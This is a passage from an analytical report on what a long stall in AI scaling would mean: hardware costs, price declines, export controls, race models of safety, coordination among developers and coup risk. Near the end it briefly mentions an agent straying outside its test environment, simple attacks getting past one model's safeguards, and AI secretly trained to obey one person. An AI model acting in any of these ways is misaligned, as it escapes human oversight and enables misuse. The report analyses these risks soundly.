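| 8 | $320,000 | The model runs, with limited room for many users at once |
| 16 | $640,000 | 118 tokens per second for a single user, or 370 with a small second model that guesses ahead |
| 64 | $2.6 million | The smallest installation Moonshot recommends |

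The speeds come from vLLM's tests on sixteen chips of the B300's generation, and Moonshot's recommendation comes from SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Servers, networking, electricity and staff cost extra. Hobbyists on the model's Hugging Face page guess that a complete cluster would cost $1 million to $1.5 million, or about $100,000 if the buyer links sixteen desktop machines and accepts slow answers. These guesses are the right order of magnitude.

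Few individuals could afford the chips needed to run the model, but a medium-sized company, a university or a government agency could. Most users don't need to own the hardware, since they can pay a hosting company by the token. The cost is mainly an obstacle to running the model privately, where no host can see what the user does or cut off access.

Memory could become a bigger obstacle if scaling stalled at much larger models. With K3's mix of precisions, a model with a little over four trillion parameters would fill an eight-chip server, leaving no memory for a conversation. A larger model would need more chips, linked closely enough to work as one machine. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so nobody outside them knows how much hardware it would take to run the best models during a stall.

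The cost of inference also makes stolen weights less useful. In Ord's scenario, thieves avoid only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold per year, and still have to pay for inference. Inference would be most of their cost if they served as many people as the leading models do. Even in a stall, when a stolen model would keep its value, a thief without chips could do little more with it than a paying customer could.

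Expensive inference could also help smaller firms. When a product costs a lot to build but almost nothing to supply to each extra customer, companies tend to cut prices and seek as many customers as possible, which leaves a handful of firms. If much of the cost instead comes from serving each customer, Ord expects there may be more room for small firms.

### How fast does a fixed capability get cheaper?

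Estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary widely. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold per year. *The Price of Progress* found a fall of five- to tenfold for a given benchmark score. To estimate how much of this came from better methods, it looked only at open-weight models, because anyone can host these and competition keeps prices near the cost of the hardware. After allowing for cheaper chips, it found that algorithms improved about threefold per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses that paper's figure for one science test, 3.2-fold, and gives a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Combined with chip improvements of about 1.3-fold, this puts the technical part of the fall at roughly fourfold per year.

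Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets a much smaller estimate. He built a price index like those that statistical agencies use for computers, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability score for each model. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% per year, or between 29% and 59% with other ways of handling errors in the scores. It did not fall during the first seven months of 2026. His data do not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, which matters more to buyers because reasoning models use many tokens.

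Most of the disagreement comes from which models each study tracks. Zhu averages over the models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would ignore, while the other two track the cheapest model that reaches a given level. His test of cost per task is also weak, because he applied one set of token counts, from July or August 2026, to all the earlier months and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. He says he can't test Epoch AI's finding. The studies of the cheapest model are the better guide for someone who wants a fixed capability at the lowest price, though Zhu's result is a good reason not to expect the typical customer's bill to fall as quickly.

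The differences become very large over a long stall. The table shows what a job that cost $1,000 at the start would cost after five years at each rate.

| What the rate measures | Fall per year | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to complete a task | 13-fold | Under one cent |
| Cheapest model at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 1 to 32 cents |
| Better methods and chips only | 4-fold | About $1 |
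| Posted prices across the market, per token | 1.7-fold (40%) | About $80 |

The fastest price declines would almost certainly not last five years. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of the highest scores on a science test fell 31-fold per year, while the price of the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold. A new capability gets cheaper quickly at first and more slowly as it ages, and frontier capabilities would age during a stall. But even the slower rates would put the job within the means of small organisations. The study also found that the cost of running the newest top models was rising 3- to 18-fold per year. That rise would presumably stop during a ceiling stall, so followers would no longer face growing costs.

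Even the models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI. A top consumer card has 32 gigabytes of memory, about a fiftieth of the size of Kimi K3's files. In Epoch AI's essay on distillation, Ho writes that he would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. These claims could both be true if small models keep up on the skills that benchmarks test and fall behind on the rest. In a stall of several years, narrow skills would probably reach home computers early, and the full range of frontier abilities much later or never.

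### Would export controls hold?

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them in October 2022. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, officials reasoned from the scaling laws that larger training runs would make better models, so a country without the best chips would fall behind. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar controls.

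The controls have left China far behind in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Huawei's to 880,000, a gap of about 25-fold. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. With only Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's own supply of this memory would raise the 2028 figure to only about 11%. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

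Those forecasts assume that Nvidia keeps improving and that its customers keep buying. In a ceiling stall, the controls look much weaker, because China's chips need only be enough for a model of a fixed standard. On paper, Huawei's output in 2026 equals nearly nine of the 100,000-chip clusters behind the largest training runs of 2024. The real capacity for training is much smaller, because many buyers share that output, Huawei's software is less mature, and half of this year's chips have slower memory and suit only one stage of inference. The runs behind the models of 2026 are probably larger as well. But when the standard is fixed, a lag of three or four years in chips only delays China. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, also predicts that they will at best slow and disrupt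 Chinese efforts.

The controls would do more to limit how widely Chinese developers could use a model once they had it. When a chip runs a model to generate text, its memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's newest chip offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. So price is less of a handicap than it looks, but Huawei can't make enough of these chips. With a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output, plus whatever its developers can smuggle or rent abroad, China could build models as good as the best American ones and still run far fewer copies.

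### Secret models and AI researchers

In a budget stall, leaders could keep their lead for some time by withholding their best models from distillers. In a ceiling stall, withholding helps less over time, because a secret model can't be better than the ceiling and the models on sale get closer to it. Withholding also requires leaders to cooperate. If OpenAI and Anthropic held back their best models but Google sold one just as good, followers would learn from Google's.

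A developer could also use a secret model in its own research. In April 2026, Ho thought AI was noticeably speeding up the leaders' research, but not enough to change the competition. He expected the effect to become large enough within a few years, and the gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In October, Epoch AI still judged that AI could not yet automate AI research.

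The economics-of-ideas equation, in which algorithmic progress depends on the compute spent on experiments, gives a rough estimate of how large the advantage could become. If fivefold yearly growth in experiment compute produces sixfold growth in algorithmic efficiency, then efficiency rises as compute to the power of ln 6 / ln 5, or about 1.1. A developer with ten times the experiment compute would eventually have methods about 13 times as efficient, if nothing leaked. Multiplied by the tenfold gap in compute, that makes a 130-fold gap in effective compute, or a lag of 17 months at g = 30.

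The measured lag is four to eight months. Either the equation overstates the value of experiments or, more likely, the leaders can't keep most of what they learn to themselves. They may be able to keep more of it private if AI systems do more of the research, because fewer employees could then take a company's methods to a rival. This is a guess, and nobody has data on it yet. But a leader that could keep its discoveries private for several years would have a much larger advantage than a lag of a few months suggests.

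### If investors retreat

A budget stall might begin with investors losing patience, and the weakest developers would probably fail first. Investors showed little sign of retreating in 2026. In a case study that August, Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's data-centre plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

If money did run short, the safest developers would be those that can pay for AI out of other businesses, such as Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba, though all four trail the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead and still rely on investors, but they have large sales. Ho notes that AI companies lose money mainly because of research, and in a stall a company with many customers could cut its research and live on the income from its existing models, which a start-up with few customers could not do. Moonshot and Z.ai would be more exposed than Alibaba, unless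 the Chinese government decided to support them.

So a retreat would probably reduce the number of developers able to train frontier models, and might leave a group of large, profitable companies that included OpenAI and Anthropic or had absorbed them. Anything the failed companies had already published would remain available, so anyone could still download Kimi K3 after Moonshot closed. The failed companies' engineers would find work elsewhere, and a glut of unwanted chips would make computing cheaper for everyone who was left. The number of people able to run a near-frontier model would keep growing, even with fewer developers.

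### Nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft

People who think capability will stay concentrated sometimes point to the atomic bomb. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, which asked young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered workable. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

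Other states evidently went without nuclear weapons for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Making fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, almost all of these states have renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Many that could have built a bomb also chose not to, often because a nuclear-armed ally protected them.

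Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that rivals can also fail to copy a technology because they lack the knowledge. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build an answer to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that had made older ones obsolete. China has had far more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite large-scale espionage. They argue that modern weapons have become so complex that plans and samples are not enough. The imitator also needs experienced engineers, specialised suppliers and organisations that know how to make thousands of parts work together, and it cannot get these by stealing files.

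This describes chipmaking well. Huawei knows what Nvidia's chips do, and its engineers can take one apart, yet the company that makes Huawei's chips can't make transistors as small as those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. It applies much less to AI models. Training a frontier model takes engineers who have worked on very large runs, but followers have repeatedly matched new models within months, some of them with much less compute. Also, someone who steals the plans for a fighter jet still has to build it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

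Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because in both cases the knowledge spreads but a scarce physical input limits who can use it. A handful of companies design and make the best AI chips and their memory, and the largest data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Legal thresholds that identify powerful models by their training compute rely on the same scarcity.

But compute is a much weaker barrier than fissile material. Businesses everywhere buy AI chips for ordinary purposes, and a developer can rent them by the hour from another country. Training doesn't use the chips up, so one cluster can train many models. Most importantly, the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and most published estimates suggest it falls by a factor of three or more each year. Nuclear non-proliferation would have been much harder if the material needed for a bomb had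 fallen that quickly.

In one respect, compute is a stronger barrier among AI developers than arsenal size is among nuclear states. A state with a few dozen warheads gets much of the deterrence that a superpower gets from thousands, but a developer with a few dozen copies of a frontier model gets very little of what a leader gets from millions. A long stall would put a frontier model within reach of many more developers than could get the chips to use it widely.

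## Why might many equal competitors be harder to govern?

Governing AI developers mostly means getting them to take precautions they would otherwise skip. A long stall would let more developers catch up with the leaders, and a developer with close rivals may have more reason to skip precautions than one with a comfortable lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this idea, which later researchers have extended and partly corrected.

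### A race in which precautions cost speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise ends in disaster.

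A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team could match the strongest if it took no precautions and the strongest took all of them.

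Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. This doesn't depend on n, because with more rivals there are more teams to overtake but a smaller chance that overtaking one of them is enough to win. Winning in a rival's place is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team is also more likely by ε to cause a disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Nobody wants to change course when the gain equals the loss:

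se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(ne)

If μ is at least ne, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne), as in the paper. The number of teams, n, matters because a team with many rivals will probably lose, and a losing team never faces the consequences of its carelessness.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. If e is 0.5 instead, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero, but it rises to 33% with three teams and 60% with five.

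In a stall, followers move closer to the leaders' level, so the range of capabilities, μ, narrows. The race depends only on the differences between teams, so it doesn't help that everybody is more capable than before. If μ falls from 1 to 0.5, safety halves, and the risk at e = 1 rises to 75% for two teams and 90% for five. Halving μ raises the risk as much as doubling the number of teams, and a long stall would probably both reduce μ and add teams.

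Armstrong and colleagues treat μ as largely a property of the technology, so the claim that a stall would lower it extends their argument. The effect would be weaker than this arithmetic suggests if leaders kept far more chips than followers, because a developer with the same model and a tenth of the chips still starts the next race behind. The percentages describe imaginary teams, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their size.

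### When rivals can see each other's scores

Real developers know roughly where they stand. Suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the strongest leads the second strongest by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It holds back as long as

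s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking a challenge, so it chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows 30% safety, a lead of 0.1 allows 10%, and no lead allows none.

The average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is μ/(n + 1). The average risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is no larger than e. The table gives this risk at maximum enmity (e = 1).

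| Teams | Capabilities unknown, μ = 1 | Capabilities unknown, μ = 0.5 | Capabilities public, μ = 1 | Capabilities public, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 80% | 90% | 83% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 91% | 95% |

The leader's level of caution, s = Δ/e, does not depend on the number of teams. Thirty rivals far behind don't make the leader any less careful, but one equally capable rival leaves it no margin. Extra teams matter only because they make it more likely that one is close behind. When capabilities are public, equality is therefore more dangerous than large numbers, and even a duopoly of equal companies is dangerous.

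Published benchmarks bring the real industry closer to this version of the model. The top AI models on Epoch AI's capabilities index are sometimes too close together to rank reliably, so a developer reading the scores would learn that it had close rivals, but not who was really ahead. The scores could stay that close for years during a stall, though they would still leave out unreleased models.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the teams are always safest when nobody knows anything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a more mixed conclusion by giving the weaker side a chance. In their model two states race, and if their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

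exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how strongly the states' scores affect who wins. At m = 0 each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows the race approaches the earlier model, in which the state with the higher score always wins. At m = 6, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Risk generally rises with m, because cutting corners helps more when a small lead decides the race.

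In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions drastically. The first effect usually outweighs the second. In one set of simulations, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge only when m was above about 6.

One of their examples is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest figures might have prevented some of that buildup. The example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because the researchers picked cases to show how its forces work.

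A stall would weaken the calming effect, because fewer developers would be far apart. The strength of the remaining effect depends on decisiveness (m). Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when nobody is sure which approach will work. Scaling by a known recipe looks like the first case. In a ceiling stall, nobody knows what will raise capability next, so equal developers might gain little by cutting corners until somebody finds a method that clearly works.

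Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues found that this happens when μ is high, meaning that differences in skill are far larger than anything a team can gain from recklessness. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, their formula gives a risk of 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. A long stall would instead narrow the differences in skill.

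### Is a close race worse than an uneven one?

A follower that is slightly behind may be more dangerous than one that has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, though, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. In those cases, closing the gap raises the danger, as in the earlier model.

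The result reverses when enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance of winning. Such a laggard gambles on a technology it barely understands, since waiting would probably mean losing. Once it has caught up, it can deploy an equally powerful system that it understands better, and the shared risk falls. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern with three racers, but they suspect that additional racers would add risk in a world without secrets, because each would have less hope of being first to a safe and effective technology.

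*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about laggards. In the experiment, 338 participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between "safe" and "unsafe" development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

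The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and neither held. Participants facing a 90% maximum risk did not play more safely than those facing 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just done so, with nearly double the odds in the full statistical model. Participants who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, though this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

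These later findings were exploratory, and the risk fell on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also harm bystanders. Each race had only two players, so the experiment didn't test how the number of competitors affects risk-taking. It does support the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, which would be worrying in a crowded field where competitors watch one another. The weaker result about falling behind is consistent with laggards taking more risks out of desperation, and a stall that let them catch up would reduce that pressure.

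### Sharing the danger of speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast N labs choose to move through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model holds the labs' spending on safety fixed. Going slower gives safety research more time. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but each lab counts only its own share, 1/N, of the danger its speed adds.

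Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a lab will accept the delay. This hurdle is

N r + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly rate at which labs discount future income, κ is how strongly early arrival improves the odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first part grows with N because each lab ignores more of the danger it causes. The second grows because each lab has more rivals from whom it can take the prize. The share π shrinks a little as labs join, but not enough to offset this.

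| Labs | Hurdle per month | Share of compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

If a common rule binds every lab, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%. The takeoff period then lasts 69 months, compared with 18 months when three labs race, and the risk falls to 6%.

The levels in the table are more assumptions than results. Gan took the 75% for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The comparison between numbers of labs is more informative, though it assumes that the total danger at a given common speed stays the same however many labs there are. Gan also tried a version in which each lab adds its own danger. Labs can then slow down as rivals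 join, but the total risk still rose in the cases he calculated, which went up to five labs.

His model also includes a case in which equality is safe, where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from one shared frontier, so none can pull ahead. Each also bears the full effect of its own research on the danger, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal, because real labs publish late and keep some research private. The case still helps clarify the disagreement about crowded fields. Equal competitors race when one of them could pull ahead, but they have much less reason to race when any advance reaches everyone at once.

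### What happens if the assumptions change?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner could completely dominate the others. If not, losing is less bad, so enmity in the model's sense is lower and every team takes more care.

Without a single winner, several developers would be running dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled this by letting the loser's precautions affect the risk as well as the winner's. Safety fell because each state received only part of the benefit of its own care. When states know nothing about their capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, safety in their model is half as high if both sides' precautions count equally as it is if only the winner's count. If the absence of a single winner also halved enmity, safety would be 1.5 times its original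 level, as long as it stayed below the cap. The absence of a single winner therefore supports the optimists only if it makes losing matter much less.

The original race model also has only one round, while real developers compete again with every release and can punish a rival that breaks an understanding. Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose their speed over time. In this model, high risk rules out perpetual racing, low risk sustains it, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain.

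Repetition helps less as numbers grow, as a standard calculation about price cartels shows. Suppose that n firms each earn 1/n of a fixed profit every period while all of them keep an agreement. A firm that breaks it takes the whole profit once and earns nothing afterwards. If a firm values the next period's profit at δ times this period's, it keeps the agreement when

(1/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

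To keep an agreement, two firms need to value the next period at least half as much as the present one. For ten firms the figure is 90%, and for thirty it is about 97%. If a firm could win the race outright by breaking the agreement, the others might have no chance to punish it, and even two patient firms could fail to cooperate.

A third assumption is that the number of teams is fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation and point out that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme. Many developers might likewise stay out of a race they would probably lose.

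The first model can be extended to let teams choose whether to enter. With e = 1 and unknown capabilities, each team wins with probability 1/n and, if it wins, succeeds with probability μ/n, so its expected payoff is μ/n². At μ = 1 that is 0.25 for each of two teams and 0.01 for each of ten, while a team that stays out gets nothing. If joining costs k, teams keep entering until μ/n² falls to k, so the largest field is about √(μ/k). High costs keep the field small, which partly answers the worry about crowding, but if a stall cut the cost of entry a hundredfold, the field could grow tenfold.

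New entrants might also have to share a limited supply of chips. Gan assumes each added lab has its own compute, which would be unrealistic if chips were scarce. But he notes that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues held the industry's total resources fixed and still found that splitting them among more competitors shifted those competitors towards speed.

Finally, precautions don't always slow a developer down. Customers dislike products that fail, and a more reliable model can do work that a less reliable one can't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should make companies invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but that frontier companies neglect the research needed to investigate and prevent rare catastrophes, which are what the race models are about. It's harder to charge customers for a slightly lower chance of a disaster that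 has never happened than for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes.

Forcing developers to spend more on safety helps, but less than one might expect. In Gan's calculation, making three labs devote 25% of their compute to safety instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, and the labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Stafford and colleagues found that a modest improvement from safety research can also raise the total risk, by making a risky technology just safe enough for rivals to deploy.

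### One careless developer may be enough

The number of developers would matter even if none of them were racing. A single developer can take some steps alone, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help people build weapons. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group in which everyone wants the common good and any member can take a step that affects all the others. If each member relies on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best for the group, because the member who most overestimates the step's benefits decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar effect in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much.

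The arithmetic is simple if every actor has the same probability p of taking a harmful step. The probability that at least one of n actors takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each actor has an independent 5% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 14% for three actors, 40% for ten and 79% for thirty. To keep the risk at 14% with thirty actors, a regulator would have to cut each actor's probability to about 0.5%. The risk also grows with time. If three developers face the same choice once a year, the chance that at least one makes the mistake within ten years is also 79%. A small field is therefore safer only if each member's probability stays low.

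The formula and Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* both assume that actors decide independently. If thirty developers all used the same test and always reached the same answer, they would be no more dangerous than one.

The risk is also much lower if developers' mistakes are partly related. Suppose developers misjudge a step only in unusually confusing cases, which arise one time in ten, and each then has a 50% chance of making the mistake. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one takes the step by mistake is about 9% with three developers and just under 10% with thirty. AI developers read the same research, hire from each other and sometimes train on each other's outputs, so their mistakes are probably related. But they also differ in who owns them, which laws they face and how badly they need attention, so a developer short of customers may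 publish a model that richer rivals would keep private. The true figure for thirty developers therefore lies somewhere between the two calculations, but nobody has the data to place it precisely.

Critics also doubt how far the unilateralist's curse applies to people who know about it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects to the idea that it affects any group of agents. A sensible developer that sees nine equally capable rivals holding back should ask whether they know something it doesn't, and become more cautious. This argument is less reassuring in a commercial race, where rivals' restraint also makes publishing more rewarding for the one company that does it.

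*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their proposed remedy, a "principle of conformity" under which people would be more reluctant to act when others in their position would not. Having more actors also raises the chance that somebody takes a useful step that the others wrongly avoid, which is part of the case for dispersal.

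### Agreements among many

Developers could agree on limits, deliberate together before a dangerous step, or follow a group decision, but each of these gets harder as the number of developers grows. A common text and a shared inspectorate would avoid most of the separate negotiations between pairs of developers. Two developers form only one pair, but ten form 45 and thirty form 435. Even with a common text, every developer would still have to accept it, and each has its own reasons to hold out for an exception.

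One developer's restraint also achieves less in a crowded field. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by one lab by slowing down themselves only if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

where Π is the value of the commercial prize and B is what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the ratio is lower, they speed up. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times B, and with ten it has to be worth more than eighty times B. A leader in a field of ten would therefore usually encourage its rivals by slowing down a little. Gan adds that a voluntary promise by every lab to go at the common pace would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again.

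Equal competitors also have less technology to offer one another in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. It finds that, when the rewards of being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is a suitable size. A follower that has already caught up has little to learn from the leader, so a long stall would leave fewer such bargains to make. Equal rivals could still promise each other restraint, but each would have to trust the other's promise or be able to check it.

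Checking compliance with an agreement would become harder mainly because training runs would shrink. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold per year, a run that needed 100,000 chips at the start of a stall would need about 400 of the same chips after five years. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its electricity use, but a cluster of 400 looks like ordinary commercial computing. More sites also mean more false alarms. If inspectors had a 2% chance of wrongly accusing each honest site, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 18% across ten honest sites and 87% across a hundred. Each false accusation would take time to resolve and reduce trust, and a government that wanted to leave the agreement could use it as a reason.

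*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and make it much harder for the rivals, presumably the United States and China, to cooperate on essential safety research. Verification requires openness, because inspectors must see inside the places that a racing developer most wants to hide.

The number of companies matters less than the number of governments. One national law can bind thirty companies as easily as three, though enforcing it costs more. The American and Chinese governments together could have covered all ten developers near the frontier in 2026. During a long stall, developers in other countries would reach the same level. Each new country would then have to join any agreement between governments or remain a place where a developer could train and publish a model beyond the agreed limits. Because published weights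 can be copied anywhere, a single country outside the agreement could undo it.

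## Why might a wide spread be safer than concentration?

In the race models, a careful winner counts as a success whatever it later does with its AI. People who distrust the likely winners may prefer a field with many strong developers, which a long stall could produce. Some of them also think society can adapt to a dangerous capability that many people have, and that trying to restrict access to it only postpones the problem.

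### Sole control of powerful AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Until now, anyone trying to take over a country has needed many people to help or at least stand aside, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI systems did their work, a would-be dictator would need far fewer willing people. The danger grows if the systems obey one person, if somebody has secretly trained them to do so, or if a few people keep the most useful capabilities to themselves.

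A long stall would make it harder to keep capabilities exclusive. A group planning a coup could not count on outwitting opponents who had an equally good model. It might still be able to run more copies than they could, since a stall does little to spread chips. Rivals could therefore check one another only if they had enough chips as well as good models. Thirty companies in one country would also not be much of a check on a government that could command all of them.

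A country could also reduce the risk of coups without adding AI developers. Even with only two AI companies, it could give its legislature, courts and opposition access to the same models as the government, and let outside auditors check the models for hidden loyalties. The risk of coups is therefore a strong argument for wide access to capable AI, but a weaker one for having many companies able to build it.

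Concentration makes supply fragile too. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that Washington blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. Anyone who had built a product on it, or was using it to find flaws in their own software, had to find a replacement. AISI lists dependability among the benefits of open-weight models, because no provider can alter or withdraw a copy that a user already has. For the same reason, it calls the risk from publishing a dangerous model irreversible. A regulator who thought Fable 5 too dangerous to sell abroad would count the suspension as a success, because a decision about one company's model was enough to cut off access.

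### Are a few leaders more careful?

Several of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 arose at leading laboratories, including the break-in at Hugging Face that led OpenAI to slow its work. The race models can account for this, because they predict little caution when two companies are nearly level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were. But competition requires at least two companies, so keeping followers out would not by itself have made the leaders careful.

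Comparing leaders' incidents with followers' is somewhat unfair to the leaders. They have more incidents because they run the most capable systems, and they are more likely to notice an incident because they employ people to watch those systems. A small developer might never find out that its agent had strayed outside its test environment.

Leading developers have done better at stopping customers from misusing their models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic designed the comparison and competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3. But safeguards also did little to hinder AISI, which has no such interest, when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek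 V4-Pro. More developers would therefore probably mean a larger number of capable models that anyone can misuse. It is harder to say whether there would also be more accidents inside laboratories, because nobody has comparable records from the smaller ones.

### One barrier or many defences

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an influential case for living with the spread of AI. They doubt that developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests reliably, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model lacks. A criminal trying to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model for a persuasive email, and so might a marketing department. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences on the target's side, in email filters,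 browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff who know what to look for. These defences work no matter who trained the model, so having more developers doesn't make them less effective.

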